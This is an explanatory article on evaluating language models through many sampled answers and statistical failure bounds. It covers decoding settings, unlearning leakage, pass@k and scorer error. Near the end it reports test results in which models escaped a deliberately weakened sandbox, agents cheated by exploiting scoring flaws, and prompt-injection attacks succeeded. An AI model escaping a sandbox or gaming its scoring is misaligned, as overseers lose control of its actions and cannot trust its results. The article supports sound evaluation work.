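# Evaluating language models by their output distribution, with high-probability guarantees

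## What a single answer leaves out

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots and coding assistants write by sampling from these probabilities, so asking the same question twice often produces different answers. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, record only one answer per question. Evaluating a model by its output distribution means considering all the answers it could give to a prompt, with the probability of each, and asking how likely it is to give one that fails. Since nobody can list all the answers, the evaluator samples some, scores them, and computes a limit on the failure rate that holds with a stated probability, such as 99%.

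Researchers often test models on a single answer for practical reasons. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to the computing time needed to generate and grade answers, and adds that researchers prefer a fixed answer for mathematics and coding because it keeps comparisons fair. *Leak@k* (2025), a study of whether models really forget deleted data, found that most tests in that field still rely on a fixed answer because it is reproducible. A single answer may be adequate for ranking models on school mathematics, but it is poorly suited to detecting failures that are unacceptable even once. If a model gives away a customer's password in one answer out of a hundred, a test that checks one random answer will miss the problem 99 times in 100, and a test that always checks the same answer may miss it every time.

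### How a model writes an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and whatever text exists so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Generation is then a loop, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, set out step by step: compute the next-token probabilities, pick a token, append it to the text, and repeat until an end-of-text token or a length limit stops the process. The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

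$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

The loop does not specify how to pick the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which gives one fixed answer per prompt, although on real hardware the probabilities can shift a little between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies this shift for models that fit on a single graphics processor, where the effect should be smallest. Sampling picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) explains that sampling token by token is mathematically the same as drawing a whole answer from the output distribution. This equivalence makes statistics possible here, because each sampled answer is a fair draw from a distribution that nobody can write down.

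Suppose a user asks a model for something it should keep secret. The first token begins a refusal with probability 0.6 and an answer with probability 0.4. Refusals never leak the secret, but 90% of answers do. Greedy decoding always chooses the refusal because it is more likely, so a test that uses it would give a leak rate of zero. With sampling, the model leaks the secret with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, or to more than a third of the users who ask. A tester who drew ten samples would have only a 1.2% chance of seeing no leak.

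These numbers are invented, but *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) reports the same pattern in models that had supposedly forgotten part of their training data. In their conference talk, Scholten and colleagues drew a similar tree for a question about a fictional character's friends, in which the greedy path names two wrong people and a sampled path names the right ones.

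### The greedy answer need not be the likeliest one

A defender of greedy decoding might say that it at least shows the model's most probable answer. Often it does not. Take the same example and let the refusal continue in three different wordings:

| First token | Continuation | Whole answer | Leaks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| refusal (0.6) | wording A (0.4) | 0.24 | no |
| refusal (0.6) | wording B (0.3) | 0.18 | no |
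| refusal (0.6) | wording C (0.3) | 0.18 | no |
| answer (0.4) | the secret (0.9) | 0.36 | yes |
| answer (0.4) | something harmless (0.1) | 0.04 | no |

Greedy decoding produces wording A, which has probability 0.24, even though the most probable whole answer is the leak, at 0.36. This happens because greedy decoding chooses the first token without considering the probabilities of later ones. Here the refusals' 0.6 is split three ways, while most of the remaining 0.4 goes to the leak. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a four-token example of the same effect, in which a sequence whose second token has a probability of only 0.3 is more probable overall, at 0.054, than the greedy one.

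Better search would help a little. Beam search keeps several partial answers at each step and extends them all; greedy decoding is the special case that keeps only one. With enough partial answers, beam search finds the most probable whole answer, but that answer can be an odd basis for judging a model. Welleck and colleagues borrow an example from coin flipping. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.51, the most probable result of 100 flips is 100 heads, which has a probability of only about 6 in 10<sup>30</sup>. Similarly, the most probable long answer can be so unlikely that users almost always see other answers.

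### Decoding settings change the distribution

Few deployed systems sample from the raw probabilities. The commonest adjustment is temperature, written $\tau$, which divides each token's score $s_w$ before the softmax:

$$\pi_\tau(w) = \frac{\exp(s_w/\tau)}{\sum_{v} \exp(s_v/\tau)}$$

This amounts to raising every next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. At $\tau = 1$, the probabilities stay the same. As $\tau$ falls towards 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, and as $\tau$ grows, all tokens approach equal probability.

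In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the probability of the answer's opening falls from 0.40 to 0.31 and the probability of a leak after it rises from 0.90 to 0.99. The overall leak rate drops from 36% to 30%, and at a temperature of 0.25 it is 16%. Raising the temperature to 2 also lowers the rate, to 34%, because the model opens an answer more often but then leaks the secret less often. Whether cooler or hotter sampling is safer therefore depends on where the failures are in the tree.

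Temperature also acts on one token at a time. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, prove that, outside special cases, no temperature setting reproduces the effect of sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. In the table, squaring the five whole-answer probabilities and rescaling them raises the probability of the leak from 36% to 51%, because the leak is the most probable single answer. Squaring and rescaling the token probabilities at each step instead, as a temperature of 0.5 does, lowers it to 30%.

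The other common settings drop improbable tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, after finding that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, repeated itself endlessly under beam search and produced gibberish when they sampled from its raw probabilities. They blamed the gibberish on the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. A fixed *k* handles this badly because the number of reasonable next words can vary from one to hundreds. The top-p set grows and shrinks with that number.

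Cutting the tail of the distribution can lower the leak rate or raise it. In the toy example, a top-p of 0.5 keeps only the refusal at the first step, so the leak rate is zero. A top-p of 0.85 keeps both openings at the first step but only the secret at the second, because the secret's probability of 0.9 already exceeds 0.85. This removes the harmless continuation and raises the leak rate from 36% to 40%.

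Temperature never reduces a token's probability to zero, but top-p can. A failure rate therefore applies to the settings under which it was measured. *BEAVER* (2025), which describes a tool for computing certain bounds on a model's outputs, likewise notes that the decoding strategy defines the distribution a bound applies to. Published experiments use different settings. Song and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 with nothing cut off, while Scholten and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9 throughout.

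### Why one has to sample or search

There are too many possible answers for an evaluator to avoid randomness by listing them all, marking the failures and adding up their probabilities. A vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens allows $|V|^m$ sequences of length $m$. With 50,000 tokens, there are more sequences of only 18 tokens than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe, and the answers that Scholten and colleagues sampled in their unlearning tests ran to 64 tokens.

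One remaining method is to sample answers and draw statistical conclusions from them. The other, which Nazeri and colleagues use, is to treat the possible answers as a tree, search it for failing branches, and add up the probabilities of the ones it finds. This sum is a lower bound on the true failure rate. Sampling is simpler and needs only the model's text, not access to its internals. This matters because, as Welleck and colleagues note, commercial interfaces increasingly withhold next-token probabilities.

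### Scores, failures and bounds

To count failures one needs a rule for what a failure is. The scorer $h$ is a function that gives each answer a value from 0 to 1. It can be a yes-or-no check, with 1 for an answer that contains the secret and 0 for one that does not, or it can be graded, for instance by how much of a reference text the answer reproduces. If $Y$ stands for a random answer drawn from the output distribution, then

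$$X = h(Y)$$

is its score, and $X$ is random because $Y$ is. This small step does a lot of work. The distribution over answers is unimaginably large, but $X$ is a single number between 0 and 1, and statisticians have had good tools for such numbers for decades.

With a yes-or-no scorer, the quantity of interest is the failure probability $p = \Pr[X = 1]$, the chance that one sampled answer to the prompt is a failure. In the toy example, $p = 0.36$. With a graded scorer, it can be the chance that $X$ exceeds a threshold, or the average of $X$. Scholten and colleagues assume a perfect scorer in their setup. Real scorers make mistakes, and a guarantee about $X$ covers whatever the scorer counts as a failure, even when the scorer is wrong.

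The evaluator never learns $p$ exactly. A model that fails once in a hundred answers will produce 100 clean samples in a row about 37% of the time, so 100 clean samples don't prove that its failure rate is zero. A high-probability bound is a limit computed from random samples by a procedure that gives a wrong limit at most a fraction alpha of the time. If alpha is 0.01, someone who repeated the procedure many times with fresh samples would get a wrong limit in at most one run in a hundred, on average.

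### Unlearning, and where the framework came from

Much of this work grew out of machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model while preserving its other abilities. An unlearning method adjusts the model's parameters so that it no longer answers questions about the data to be removed (the forget set) but still does well on the data to be preserved (the retain set). The forget set might hold personal records or copyrighted text, and leaking such material in a small fraction of answers can be as damaging as leaking it in all of them. A method that changes only the most probable tokens can pass a test that uses greedy decoding, even though the model can still reveal the knowledge through slightly less probable tokens.

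Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, at the Technical University of Munich, released their framework in October 2024 and presented it in a talk at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Its statistics came from research on image classifiers. A tiny change to an image's pixels can flip the label a classifier gives it, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed a way to certify that the label will not flip. They add random noise to an image many times and record the classifier's label each time. As *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) explains, a first batch of noisy copies identifies the majority label, and a second batch gives a lower limit on that label's probability. The limit comes from the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact confidence bound from 1934 for counts of yes-or-no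 outcomes. The bound is distribution-free, meaning it requires no assumptions about how the classifier behaves on noisy images.

That property carries over to text, where nobody has a usable description of the output distribution either. An image classifier needs artificial noise to produce varied outputs. A language model that samples its answers supplies the randomness itself. The procedure of Scholten and colleagues has three steps:

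1. Sample $n$ answers $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ to the prompt, independently of one another.
2. Score each answer, $X_i = h(Y_i)$.
3. Compute the metric $M(X_1, \dots, X_n)$.

The metric $M$ can be chosen to suit the application. The paper gives bounds on the failure probability, on the chance of exceeding a threshold, and on the mean and standard deviation of the score. Most of its experiments use $n = 1{,}024$ and $\alpha = 0.01$.

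Scholten and colleagues call this the first formal probabilistic evaluation framework for language models, a claim that holds best when read narrowly. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, had already used rigorous upper bounds on risk to choose between prompts. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2024) had applied the Clopper–Pearson bound to model responses, with the randomness coming from prefixes added to the prompts. Scholten and colleagues added a guarantee about the spread of answers to one fixed prompt. Priority is hard to track in a field this young. In July 2026, Nazeri and colleagues still described the use of Clopper–Pearson intervals for harmful outputs to a fixed prompt as new, although Scholten and colleagues had computed such bounds for toxic answers in 2024.

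## How far greedy scores and sampled behaviour differ

The gap between a model's greedy score and its sampled behaviour can be negligible or very wide, and greedy decoding can make a model look better or worse than it is. Some of the widest gaps come from safety tests, where developers have trained models to make refusal the most probable answer to a harmful request.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with safety training on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that covers categories such as fraud and hate speech. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safety training. For each request, the researchers generated one greedy answer and 10,000 sampled answers at a temperature of 1. A small language model fine-tuned as a judge scored every answer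 from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns measure different things, and it would be a mistake to read the second as a corrected version of the first. If a model fails on a request with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ independent answers is

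$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000 and $k$ at 10,000, this comes to 63%. The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B could therefore come from failure probabilities of only a few in 10,000 on most of the requests. It is not the chance that someone who sends one of these requests once will get help with it. A comparison with the greedy column would need the share of harmful answers among all the samples, which the table does not include.

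Counting requests with at least one harmful answer also magnifies the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. The Olmo-3-7B row suggests that the judge was more accurate than that. It flagged nothing for 82% of requests, so its false-alarm rate on Olmo's answers was probably no higher than about 2 in 100,000. At the same rate, false alarms alone would account for about 18% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B, far short of 74%. But the rate could differ between models, since they word their refusals differently.

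The count still matters in deployment because a popular model gets the same kinds of request very often and a determined user can ask again. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each. Such a model would produce one harmful answer a day on average.

### A ranking that reverses

Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to five requests. Angell and colleagues found that under sampling, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but this changed after about 1,000 samples per request. By 10,000 samples, Llama was clearly worse.

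An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose model A can give a harmful answer to 80% of requests, with a probability of 1 in 2,000 per sample, while model B can do so on only 60% of requests, but with a probability of 1 in 200. After 100 samples per request, a tester will have seen a harmful answer on about 4% of requests for A and 24% for B. After 10,000 samples the figures are 79% and 60%, so A looks worse. Yet a user who sends one random request is 7.5 times as likely to get a harmful answer from B. Taking more samples doesn't settle which model is worse, because the count at 10,000 mostly reflects how many requests can fail at all, while the average failure rate reflects how often users will see a failure.

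Scholten and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between the toxicity of the greedy answer and the mean toxicity of sampled answers, which is what a user can expect from one answer. They took the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, another public set of requests that models should refuse, and sampled 1,024 answers to each from Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, with 128 tokens per answer. A trained classifier gave the probability that an answer was toxic. For all three models, the mean for the sampled answers was higher than the greedy answer's score, but the plots behind this comparison show only a single request.

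Scholten and colleagues plotted upper bounds on the failure probability for the full set of 100 requests and concluded that greedy decoding consistently underestimates toxicity. However, a bound above zero does not by itself mean that the model produced anything harmful. At their alpha of 0.01, even 1,024 harmless answers in a row give an upper bound of about 0.45%.

### Where greedy decoding scores higher

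On ordinary capability benchmarks, greedy decoding usually gets the better score. Song and colleagues compared it with the average of 16 to 128 sampled runs on seven benchmarks. These are some of their results, in the points that each benchmark awards:

| Model | Benchmark | Greedy | Sampled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | HumanEval (writing code) | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | HumanEval | 89.6 | 84.1 |
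| Qwen2-7B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | MixEval (mostly short answers) | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended instructions) | 26.8 | 29.2 |

Sampling lowered scores most on mathematics and code, plausibly because a long solution offers many chances to go wrong. If a program has 200 tokens where a bad choice would break it, and sampling makes a bad choice 0.3% of the time, only 55% of the programs will work. Song and colleagues found the smallest differences on MixEval and MMLU, which they attribute to the narrow range of possible answers. Sampling generally did better than greedy decoding only on AlpacaEval, perhaps because its tasks are easier and half of them are requests for information.

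Qwen2-7B solved one GSM8K question under greedy decoding, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers to that question were wrong. The safety tests showed the same pattern, with a refusal in place of the correct solution. In both cases the most probable path is the one the developers wanted, so a greedy test makes the model look more reliable than it is when it samples.

Switching from greedy decoding to sampling can also change how models rank. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, Qwen2-7B scored slightly higher than Llama-3-8B under greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but lower under sampling (16.1 to 18.4).

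All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones, so I don't expect the gaps to be the same size in current models. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the comparison, scored at most 5.5 points lower with sampling than with greedy decoding on each of the six benchmarks in the main results. But within two model families, Song and colleagues found no tendency for larger models to vary less.

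### Any success or every success

Researchers who do sample need a way to turn several answers per question into one score. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) lists two widely adopted strategies for evaluating models, greedy decoding and random sampling scored with pass@k. The metric pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Its stricter relative pass^k is the chance that all $k$ are correct. For a question that the model gets right with probability $p$, and independent answers,

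$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

In the GSM8K example, $p$ is about 0.11. With ten attempts, the model has a 69% chance of getting the question right at least once and practically no chance of getting it right every time.

A benchmark score averages these values over questions, and two models with the same average accuracy can then come out very differently. Suppose a steady model always solves half the questions and solves the other half 20% of the time, while an erratic model solves every question 60% of the time:

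| | Average accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 60% | 84% | 50% |
| Erratic model | 60% | 99% | 8% |

The erratic model is better for a programmer who can test five candidate programs and keep one that works, but the steady model is much better for a company that wants a customer-service agent to handle the same complaint correctly every time.

Evaluators don't know $p$ and have to estimate both metrics from samples. With $n$ answers to a question, $c$ of them correct, the standard method averages over every way of choosing $k$ answers from the $n$:

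$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 12 of 20 answers are correct, the estimated pass@5 is 99.6% and the estimated pass^5 is 5.1%. Substituting 12/20 for $p$ in $p^k$ gives a pass^5 of 7.8% instead. This method overestimates pass^5 on average, because overestimating $p$ raises $p^5$ by more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

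In the safety results, the sampled column of Angell and colleagues is pass@10,000 for an attacker, who needs only one harmful answer. The matching score for the developer, who needs every answer to be harmless, is pass^10,000, and for each request the two scores add up to one. A high pass@k is therefore desirable when it measures success at mathematics but not when it measures success at misuse. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, reached 97.7% on GSM8K when the researchers kept the best of 256 answers to each question. If the questions had asked for something dangerous, sampling repeatedly would have helped an attacker in the same way.

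### The case for a fixed answer

Evaluators have good reasons to stay with greedy decoding. The most obvious is that it takes far less computation. Angell and colleagues had to generate and judge 3.13 million sampled answers per model, compared with 313 for the greedy test. Sampling on that scale is feasible for short replies from small models, but an agent can work on a single task for hours, so even ten runs of each task may be too many.

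Greedy decoding also removes the randomness of sampling. For Qwen2-7B on HumanEval, the best and worst of the 128 sampled runs were 27.4 points apart, so a researcher who published one sampled run could report a large improvement that was due only to chance. This is a strong argument against relying on a single sampled run, but it doesn't make the greedy score a good estimate of the average. Llama-3-8B's greedy score on HumanEval was higher than all 128 of its sampled runs, and any of those runs would have been closer to the sampled average.

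Some systems run greedily. If a company uses a model at temperature zero to extract dates from invoices, its customers get the greedy answer, and a failure rate measured at a temperature of 1 doesn't describe the product they use. I find this argument convincing for such systems, but it doesn't extend far beyond them. Models still sample at low temperatures, and the toy model of the previous section leaked its secret in 16% of answers at a temperature of 0.25. Users of open models can also choose the settings themselves. Angell and colleagues cite 2023 work by Huang and colleagues, who got models to answer harmful requests only by searching over decoding settings.

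The greedy score sometimes equals the sampled mean, as it did for Qwen2-7B on MixEval. Scholten and colleagues found the same for two of the unlearning methods they tested. In these cases, one greedy run accurately estimates average behaviour with little compute, but the evaluator has to sample to find out whether a model is such a case. The mean can also hide serious leaks. A mean leakage score of 0.3 could come from a model that always reveals a harmless 30% of a text, or from one that reveals all of it in three answers out of ten. Scholten and colleagues found considerable spread around the mean for both unlearning methods.

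### Temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Reproducibility is the other main argument for greedy decoding, but in practice the same prompt does not always produce the same greedy answer. Fixing the random seed does not solve this, because greedy decoding involves no random choices for the seed to control.

Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different text.

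Rounding would give the same result every time if the order of the additions never changed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why the order changes, drawing on an analysis by He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Even if the computation is repeatable for a given batch, a user can't control who else is sending requests. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that evaluations and language-model judges both rely on greedy decoding being repeatable. A judge at temperature zero could therefore grade the same answer differently if asked twice.

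*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small test of this effect, in which the model Qwen3-8B answered one prompt greedily in five different batches. The reference answer came from a batch containing only that prompt. The answer from a batch of eight identical prompts diverged from the reference at the 58th token, while the answers from batches of 32 and 128 identical prompts, and from a mixed batch of 128, matched it. Batching can therefore change a greedy answer, but one prompt is too few to estimate how often it does.

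*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against making models deterministic, but it describes systems with specially written software that produce identical outputs, bit for bit, however the server groups the requests. Evaluators can get the reproducibility expected from greedy decoding by running an open model on such a system, but they depend on the provider for it when they test a commercial model over the internet.

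The same fix also makes sampling reproducible. Once the probabilities are stable, a fixed random seed will produce the same 1,000 sampled answers every time, so exact repeatability is no reason to prefer greedy decoding. Even without exact repeatability, sampled results are statistically reproducible. If two laboratories each drew 1,024 answers from the toy model, which leaks 36% of the time, their estimates would usually agree to within about four percentage points.

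Rounding errors, however, change the greedy choice only where two tokens are nearly tied, so the variation at temperature zero is not a sample from the output distribution. The toy model's two opening tokens are far from tied, so it will refuse in every greedy run.

### What developers and testers report now

As of late 2026, evaluations have moved some way from relying on a single greedy answer, at least for capabilities. Developers publish a system card, a report on abilities and risks, with each major model. According to Digital Applied (2026), the June card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reported coding scores averaged over five trials with default sampling settings, unless otherwise noted. Running five trials per task makes the average considerably steadier but is of little use for finding rare failures, since a failure with a probability of 1% will turn up in five runs only about 5%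 of the time.

Published rates in safety tests are often averages over scenarios. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment they were not supposed to leave. In more than 1,800 scenarios, most of them solvable only by escaping, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 3.1% of the time, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The article does not give the number of runs per scenario. The model could have reached 3.1% by escaping every time in 3.1% of the scenarios and never in the rest, or by having a 3.1% chance of escaping in each. One run per scenario could not distinguish these cases. Repeating a randomly chosen scenario 1,000 times would most likely produce no escapes in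 the first case and about 31 in the second.

The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public comparison of models, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, on 1 December. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of completing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios. Gray Swan must have run the scenarios repeatedly, because one cheat in 25 runs would be 4%. But it gave neither the number of runs nor a margin of error in its launch announcement.

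How certain we can be about the top of this ranking depends on the number of runs. If the 0.8% came from one cheat in 125 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.02% to 4.4%, which includes the figure for Claude Fable 5.2. If it came from 20 cheats in 2,500 independent runs, the interval would be about 0.5% to 1.2%, and Astra's lead would be much more secure. Gemini 3.8 Flash would be far from both models with any plausible number of runs.

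In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The tracker measures how often at least one of several such attacks succeeds. iAfrica reports that within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If every attack on a given model had the same independent chance of success, these figures would correspond to about 0.15% and 17% per attack. Real attacks probably vary in wording and strength, so the tracker's figures mix the randomness of a model's answers with differences between prompts.

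## Deciding what the guarantee covers and how answers are scored

A claim such as "this model leaks the secret in at most 0.45% of its answers, with 99% confidence" covers only answers that the model produces in the same way as the samples. It also depends on the rule for what counts as a leak. Evaluators should decide how answers are produced and scored before they sample, because choosing afterwards can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose someone computes a 99% bound under each of 20 configurations and publishes only the lowest. Each bound has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 20%. The simplest remedy is to divide alpha, the allowed chance of error (here 1%), by the number of configurations tried.

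### What has to stay the same

The prompt is everything the model reads, including the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is usually hidden from users. A bound measured with a protective system prompt doesn't apply when someone downloads the model and runs it without that prompt.

The limit on answer length also affects the score. Under the 64-token limit that Scholten and colleagues used, a model that evades the question for 80 tokens and then answers it would be scored as safe. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the evaluator has to decide whether a secret that appears only in the reasoning counts as a leak.

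Defining the failure is often harder. For example, it may be unclear whether an answer containing half a password counts as a leak. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two human raters sorted 240 answers to harmful requests into safe, harmful and ambiguous. After settling their disagreements, they rated only 132 as safe or harmful. The set deliberately included many answers on which automatic judges had disagreed, so ambiguity is probably rarer in ordinary samples. Still, a yes-or-no scorer has to count each partial answer as either a failure or a success, and the failure rate can depend heavily on that choice.

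The samples must also be independent. If an evaluator asks the same question 1,000 times within one conversation, the model's earlier answers are in its context, and it may repeat them. Reusing one random seed for every request is worse, because it can produce 1,000 copies of a single answer. If that answer is harmless, the correct upper bound on the failure probability, at 99% confidence, is 99%, the same as for one sample.

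### A bound at top-p 0.9 does not cover top-p 1.0

Suppose a model chooses its first token with these probabilities, and that it leaks the secret 90% of the time once it has begun an answer:

| First token | Probability | At top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| refusal, wording A | 0.70 | kept |
| refusal, wording B | 0.22 | kept |
| opening of an answer | 0.05 | removed |
| something harmless | 0.03 | removed |

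The two refusals have a combined probability of 0.92, so a top-p of 0.9 removes everything else and the model never leaks. An evaluator who draws 1,024 samples will see no leaks and compute a 99% upper bound of 0.45%, which is correct for this setting. At a top-p of 1.0, the model leaks with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%, ten times the bound. Drawing more samples at top-p 0.9 would lower the bound, making it more misleading for anyone who applied it to top-p 1.0.

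The difference between sampling with and without a top-p cut can grow with the length of the answer. A top-p of 0.9 removes up to 10% of the probability at each token. In the worst case, a 64-token answer sampled without the cut has a 0.9<sup>64</sup> chance, or about 0.1%, of containing none of the removed tokens. The chance is usually much higher because models are confident about most tokens, but the evaluator can't assume so.

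*Leak@k* shows how much this setting can matter. Its experiments used Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU, a benchmark in which models must forget facts about fictional authors. At a top-p of 0.2, leakage stayed almost constant as the number of samples per question rose to 128, even at a temperature of 1, but at a top-p of 1.0 it rose with the number of samples, even at a temperature of 0.2. Leakage probably stayed almost constant at the lower top-p because only the most probable token is kept whenever its probability is at least 0.2, which makes sampling almost greedy.

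A test at top-p 1.0 doesn't cover stricter settings, because a stricter setting can raise the leak rate, as it did in the earlier toy model. A developer who lets users choose between several settings should test each one and divide alpha among them.

### What each scorer misses

Suppose the secret is in the sentence "The patient's access code for the clinic portal is 4417." Two cheap scorers can go wrong in opposite ways:

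| Answer | Reveals the code? | Keyword match | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's access code for the clinic portal is 9052 | no | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4417 | yes | 1 | 0.1 |
| It is forty-four seventeen | yes | 0 | 0.1 |
| The clinic has 4417 patients | no | 1 | 0.3 |

Keyword matching checks whether the answer contains a given string. Scholten and colleagues used it for questions about Harry Potter, where the presence of a name is often enough to score the answer. It is fast and easy to check, but it misses paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and it flags the right string in the wrong context.

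ROUGE-L measures word overlap by finding the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its recall form divides the length of that series by the number of words in the reference. The answer with the wrong code scores 0.9 because nine of the ten words match, while the secret alone scores 0.1.

*Leak@k* reports a case of this problem. A model was asked to name the genre in which a fictional author writes, and its answer nearly matched the reference sentence but named the wrong genre. The answer scored 0.8 on ROUGE-L and 0.826 on cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two texts' meanings. A correct answer to a different question had a cosine similarity of 0.868, so a threshold would have very little room to separate right answers from wrong ones.

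Scholten and colleagues used ROUGE-L for their TOFU experiments. Their bounds are valid for word overlap, but neither high nor low overlap shows whether a model remembers the fact. ROUGE-L works better when the reference contains only the secret. *Leak@k* uses it for MUSE-News, a benchmark of short-answer questions about news articles, where it has the advantage of giving partial credit.

An entailment model is a classifier trained to decide whether one text implies another. In the genre example, it correctly gave the wrong answer a score of 0. It can recognise a paraphrase, but its yes-or-no output doesn't show partial leaks. It also doesn't apply strict logic. In another TOFU example, it accepted an answer that mentioned only two of the three themes the reference listed for an author's books. It may also reject the bare answer "4417" if the input omits the question, because a number alone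 doesn't imply the whole sentence.

Multiple-choice tests avoid comparing texts, but they can miss what a model writes along with its choice. In a test of hazardous biological knowledge, *Leak@k* found an unlearned model that picked a wrong option and then revealed sensitive information in its explanation.

A language model judge can read the question, the reference and the answer together, so it could handle all four answers in the table, but its mistakes are harder to predict. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognised explicit harm such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Even on the 132 clear answers in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, GPT-4o matched the human label on only 103 and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, on 102. Those 132 answers were harder than average, for the same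 reason that so many of the 240 were ambiguous.

*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, includes a fuller check. Annotators labelled 500 answers without knowing the judge's verdict:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Human: safe | 271 | 43 |
| Human: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge missed very few unsafe answers, but it flagged 14% of the safe ones, often because they touched on a sensitive topic. It labeled 45% of all answers unsafe, while the humans labeled 37% unsafe. An error of this size is tolerable when a third of answers are unsafe, but it makes the judge close to useless on its own when failures are rare.

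### How scorer errors change the failure rate

Let $p$ be the true failure probability. The sensitivity $s$ is the chance that the scorer flags a true failure, and the false-positive rate $f$ is the chance that it flags a harmless answer. A random answer is a flagged failure with probability $sp$ and a flagged harmless answer with probability $f(1-p)$. The flagged rate is therefore

$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

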